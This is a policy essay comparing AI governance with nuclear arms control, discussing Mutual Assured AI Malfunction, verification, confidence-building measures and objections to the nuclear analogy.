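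Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. It begins with spying, then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, attacks on unrelated targets. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, as a precedent for covert sabotage.

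They also borrow ways to keep the standoff stable. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Similarly, states would agree not to protect their data centres inside mountains or deep underground. They would build the centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and allow some inspection so that rivals did not attack ordinary commercial services by mistake.

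Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but its penalty is much smaller. Mutual assured destruction threatened a government with the loss of its country, while MAIM mostly threatens it with the loss of a project. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals have a 90% chance of noticing a dangerous project and, if they notice it, an 80% chance of stopping it. They would stop 72% of such projects. A 72% chance of national destruction would deter almost any leader. But a leader who expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept a 72% chance of losing some data centres, and then try again. Over four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 73%.

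MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state can retaliate after nuclear weapons have hit it, so it does not need to guess what its enemy is about to do. MAIM works only if the sabotage comes before the rival succeeds. A government would have to decide from incomplete intelligence that a training program was about to become dangerous. If it acted too early, it might attack a harmless project, and if it waited too long, it might lose its chance. Secrecy makes this harder, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's willingness to attack to be common knowledge but also value cyberattacks that leave few signs. A government that blamed a failed training run on faulty software would not learn from it that its rival was willing to attack.

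Attacks on unfinished weapons programmes may therefore be a closer nuclear precedent for MAIM. In June 2025 the United States and Israel struck nuclear facilities in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did. But the main targets of MAIM would be the United States and China, which already have nuclear arsenals, so an attack on either could start the kind of war that the threat was meant to prevent.

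In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that either country would start a war over apparently harmless research. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. But the paper does not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if companies learned to protect their systems from hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

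Hendrycks and colleagues reply that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary because AI projects are so easy to hack. That may be true today, but if deterrence depends on hacking, good computer security becomes a threat to peace. Yet they also want to keep terrorists from stealing the models, which the same security would help to do. They claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. If so, it has not stopped the Trump administration from openly pursuing "global AI dominance", though its rivals may not yet think American projects are close enough to superintelligence to be worth attacking.

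### Proposals for limits in 2026

Fujimoto and Benz wrote in 2026 that they used nuclear arms control as their main model for limits on military AI because it deals with dangers on a similar scale and has the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could check. They want AI researchers to help invent a tool for verifying limits on AI, as neutron detectors do for nuclear weapons. One candidate is interpretability, which tries to work out what an AI system is doing from its internal computations, but its methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

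Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for binding limits. In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, another Cold War practice, in which rivals share information and cooperate without giving up any weapons. Such measures need less verification than a ban but restrain rivals less.

Rendall and colleagues note that many proposals for avoiding an AI race have precedents in plans to control nuclear weapons. They cite recent calls for restrictions, including *AI 2040: Plan A* from the AI Futures Project (2026) and MacAskill's proposal for a global convention (2026). They expect an international AI agency or monopoly to face some of the same obstacles as the plans for atomic energy. Joint research on AI safety might succeed even if everything else failed, and whoever first deployed superintelligence would then be more likely to know how to align it with human aims.

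Nuclear history only partly supports that hope. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which Hatz also reviews, found that the results depended heavily on complexity and trust. To explain a complicated safety system, each side had to risk exposing sensitive information about its weapons. American and Chinese AI companies might face the same problem if using a safety method required knowing how the other company had trained its model.

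*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty and discusses relevant precedents for each article. It says these precedents show that similar measures are politically and practically feasible, but do not guarantee that they would work for AI.

### The case against the analogy

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for lessons from nuclear history to carry over. Nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important military use, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry. A government that restricted AI as tightly as plutonium would also restrict its uses in medicine, banking and logistics.

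Some analysts describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips meet it only partly, since smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Once a developer releases a model openly, people can copy it without limit. Horowitz and Kahn add that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

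Rules on AI would also have to bind private companies as well as governments. Diplomats began to negotiate over nuclear weapons after the world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a future technology may cause no such visible harm until it is too late, and that the dangers of AI accidents can seem subtle or far-fetched. Without a shared experience of disaster, governments may never agree on what they are trying to prevent.

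These points make a strong case against treating AI in general like nuclear material, but a weaker one against limiting the few most advanced projects. Horowitz and Kahn admit that superintelligence might give whoever built it a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned mainly with that possibility. The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of AI and partly because they differ on whether superintelligence is likely enough to plan for.

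The objection that AI has had no Hiroshima is also weaker than it first appears. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded governments that atomic weapons were terrible, but sixteen months later they failed to agree on how to control them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took another two decades. A disaster caused by AI might likewise convince everyone of the danger and still leave China and the United States unable to agree on who should stop first.

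Horowitz and Kahn also object that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work. They prefer models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for products that many people use. This approach would suit faulty medical software well but would do much less about a government secretly racing to build superintelligence, because standards bodies depend on members who want their products to be safe and compatible.

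### Can the differences themselves be instructive?

Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a useful lesson. This is a good reason to do the research. Comparing chips to uranium helped draw attention to hardware, which inspectors have some chance of monitoring, and it shows which new tools they would need.

However, her reply makes the analogy very hard to refute. If the two technologies are alike, researchers can copy a policy, and if they differ, they can learn from the difference. By that standard, almost any comparison would be useful, including one between AI and fire. A fairer test would be whether nuclear history teaches something that people could not easily have learned by studying AI directly. An engineer doesn't need to know about plutonium to see that an AI model is a file that can be copied. But someone who studied only AI might not expect a treaty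 to fail over the order of disarmament steps, or standard inspection rules to take thirteen years.

The defence of nuclear concepts is weakest for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hatz presents as an example of how they help people describe a rivalry precisely. The name suggests the stability of mutual assured destruction, which depended on weapons that would survive an attack and make the attacker's ruin certain. MAIM lacks both conditions. People who compared it with the attacks on Iran would probably expect sabotage, delay and renewed attempts.

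Hatz also values the analogy because it makes bold policies easier to imagine. But supporters of an AI race can use it as easily as supporters of international control, since the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan both date from the 1940s. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches human abilities.
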